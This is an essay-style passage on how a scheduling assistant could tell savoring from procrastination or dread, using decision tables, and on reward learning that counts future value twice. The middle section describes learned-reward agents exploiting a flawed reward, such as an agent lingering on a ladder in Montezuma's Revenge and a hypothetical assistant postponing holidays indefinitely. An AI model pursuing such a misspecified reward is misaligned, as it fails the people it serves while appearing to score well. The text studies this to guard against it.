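Suppose an assistant program schedules one person's holidays and medical appointments. The person is free this weekend but asks to take a short trip next week. The trip is worth 10 if taken now, and the person's leave expires at the end of the year. The table uses the earlier rates for savoring and discounting. It assumes that someone who savors the trip would keep to the plan, while a procrastinator would ask for another week every time.

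| What the assistant does | Value if the person is savoring | Value if the person is procrastinating |
|---|---|---|
| Books the trip for now | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Moves the trip a week whenever asked | 12.1 | 0 |
| Books next week and holds the date | 12.1 | 9.3 |

If the assistant mistakes savoring for irrational delay, it removes a pleasure worth 2.1. If it mistakes procrastination for savoring, the person loses the whole trip. With only the first two options, it should grant every request only if it is more than 83 percent sure that the person is savoring. The third option makes the diagnosis much less important because it preserves the week of savoring and reduces the procrastinator's loss to 0.7.

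In similar advice to Marketplace (2010), Shu said to keep waiting if you enjoy it and nothing will spoil, but to set a deadline if you might forget the treat. People sometimes want such limits. Frederick and colleagues describe a course in which students could have made all three papers due at the end of term, yet many chose earlier deadlines. But few spaced the deadlines evenly, and the rest did worse. An assistant might therefore help by suggesting the date as well as holding it. A firm date also has drawbacks, since the person may fall ill or learn something that makes the trip less attractive.

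Offering more choices could make procrastination worse. In a model that Frederick and colleagues describe, someone who would have spent half an hour straightening the garage shelves never does it, because they keep planning to clean the entire garage. Similarly, an assistant that kept suggesting better but more demanding holidays could lead a procrastinator to take no holiday at all.

A short delay can make a medical appointment worse, because the person dreads it while waiting. Suppose the person asks for the first available slot, but the assistant treats this as an irrational rush and books the following week. The appointment is then worth −12.1 instead of −10, on the same scale as the holiday. Dread can also make people avoid appointments. In Loewenstein's model, an appointment two months away is worth −7.4, which is better than the first available slot, so an assistant that considered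 only pain and dread would keep postponing a checkup while an illness got worse.

In the University of Bath's *New research reveals how dread shapes decision making*, Chris Dawson points out that people may avoid medical screening if the results take a long time to arrive. An assistant could look for a clinic that gives same-day results, so that the person still has the test but with less dread. It should also learn a person's timing preferences for holidays and appointments separately, because Harris found that people's timing preferences for different unpleasant experiences were correlated with each other but unrelated to their preferences for rewards.

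### Counting the future twice

The assistant can correctly infer that the person likes having a trip booked but get the reason wrong. Part of the appeal is savoring, and the rest is the value of the trip itself. A reward model that credits the trip's value to both the wait and the trip counts it twice.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this can do. They define a learned reward $\hat r$ that mixes the true reward $r$ with the value function $V_*$, which measures how much reward a state leads to later:

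$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of value in the mixture. (Rescaling $\hat r$ or adding a constant makes no difference.)

Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal pays a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. An agent that always moves on spends an average of $1/\epsilon$ steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so its average reward per step is

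$$\frac{M-1}{1/\epsilon+2}$$

With $M=20$ and $\epsilon=1/15$, this is about 1.12. But the intermediate state leads straight to the goal, so its value is 16.8 higher than the common state's. If $\beta$ is at least 0.13, the mixed reward makes it best to stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible average. With $M=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, a share of about 0.2 percent is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any share, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

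Holidays have both features that Marklund and colleagues consider dangerous. The rewarding state is rare, and the state that leads to it is easy to return to but gives much less reward. In the countdown example, savoring on the last day before the champagne is worth 0.086, but the state's total value is 1.08 because the champagne comes next. A reward model that assigned that day the full 1.08 would overrate it by a factor of more than 12. An assistant maximizing this reward would keep a holiday booked all year and postpone it just before each departure.

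Ordinary comparison data can produce this error. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point and judge each step by where it leads, the standard method of Christiano and colleagues learns the value function plus a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues expect future value to influence real reward models similarly, though probably not according to their exact formula.

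Savoring makes the error harder to spot. In Loewenstein's model, the pleasure of waiting is proportional to the discounted value of what is coming, and Story and colleagues suggest that dread may simply be the discounted expectation of pain. A reward function that includes some future value can therefore be correct for someone who savors but wrong for someone who doesn't. The two cases differ when the event never arrives. A person stops savoring a holiday once they no longer expect it to happen, but the mistaken reward function still assigns reward to booking it.

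Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a possible remedy, which is to score each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state:

$$\text{score}(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The program learns both $r$ and $V$ from people's comparisons. If the state includes a countdown and the person's beliefs, savoring can stay in $r$ while the value of the coming trip goes into $V$. The method would not show whether a particular delay was a mistake, because it still assumes the person prefers whatever scores higher.

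### Observations that separate the explanations

A postponed pleasure might reflect savoring, procrastination over some immediate effort, noise in the person's choices, or a fixed reward for every day of waiting. The table compares what each explanation predicts for six observations. It assumes that savoring is strong enough to make a short delay worthwhile.

| Observation | Savoring | Procrastination | Noise | Reward for waiting | Has anyone run it? |
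|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices among dates before and beyond the peak | Value rises, then falls | The same, but only if starting takes effort | No later date is preferred on average | Value always moves in one direction | Partly |
| Brief and long events with equal total enjoyment | More delay for the brief one | More delay for whichever is harder to start | No difference | Almost no difference | Only indirectly |
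| A delayed treat, announced or kept secret | Better if announced | No difference | No difference | No difference | For an unpleasant event |
| A wait with nothing at the end | Worth nothing | Worth nothing | Worth nothing | As good as any other wait | No direct test |
| Reports of feeling during the wait | Pleasure that grows | Unease, or no particular feeling | No link to the choice of date | The same pleasure every day | Partly |
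| A new choice after an explanation of the framing | Keeps the delay | Calls the delay a mistake and welcomes a deadline | As random as before | Keeps the delay | For wages |

The first test does not separate savoring from procrastination unless the experimenter removes the effort, because both can make an intermediate date the most attractive. Evidence of a peak at intermediate delays is also limited. Loewenstein's result for the kiss was imprecise, and only two people in the shock experiment disliked intermediate delays most. None of the 30 people in the dental experiment did, even with delays of up to eight months.

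The brief and long events have to give equal total enjoyment. Otherwise a fixed reward for waiting would also predict more delay for the brief event, because postponing it loses less value. Hardisty's result for leg amputation is the closest evidence, but it is weak because an amputation differs from a dental appointment in much more than duration.

Announcing a treat in advance is the most useful test because it should make a difference only if the person savors the treat. In the champagne example, knowing a week ahead adds 0.28 to the value. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the person would choose the announced treat 57 percent of the time. An observer would then need about 400 choices to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference at the usual significance level. With a coefficient of 10, about ten choices would be enough. Some people also enjoy surprises, which would hide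 part of the effect. The nearest equivalent for dread is Harris's study of when people want to learn about an unpleasant event. The experiments on early news about rewards also vary what people know while they wait.

Testing a learner on a wait with nothing at the end would show whether it has inferred a fixed reward for waiting. The learner that inferred such a reward from the champagne choices assigned a value of 6.55 to a bottle that is never opened, so it should predict that people will choose waiting for nothing over a treat worth 1 now.

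Several researchers have collected reports of feelings, including the daily-life reports in *Waiting for Merlot*. Harris compared how real and imagined dread developed over time, and the results fitted the view that dread drives people's choices. A decisive study would record people's feelings throughout a wait they had chosen, then check whether those who enjoyed it more chose longer waits next time. Procrastinators might not always report unease, since someone can put off a task without thinking about it.

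In the wage study, researchers explained the framing to people and asked them again, but nobody seems to have repeated this test with people who postpone treats. An experiment on deadlines, described in UCLA Anderson Review, provides some indirect evidence. Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave 64 students a $6 café certificate. Nearly a third of those with a three-week deadline used it, compared with 6 percent of those with two months. A person who savors and keeps to a plan would use the certificate under either deadline, so most of the students who didn't use it were probably procrastinating or had forgotten. But $6 is a small amount, and people may treat a café certificate differently from a bottle of champagne.

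The scheduling assistant could get some evidence from a simpler test, which is to offer to make all the arrangements for the trip. Someone who was putting off the effort should then want the first free weekend, while someone who was savoring the trip should still want the one after.
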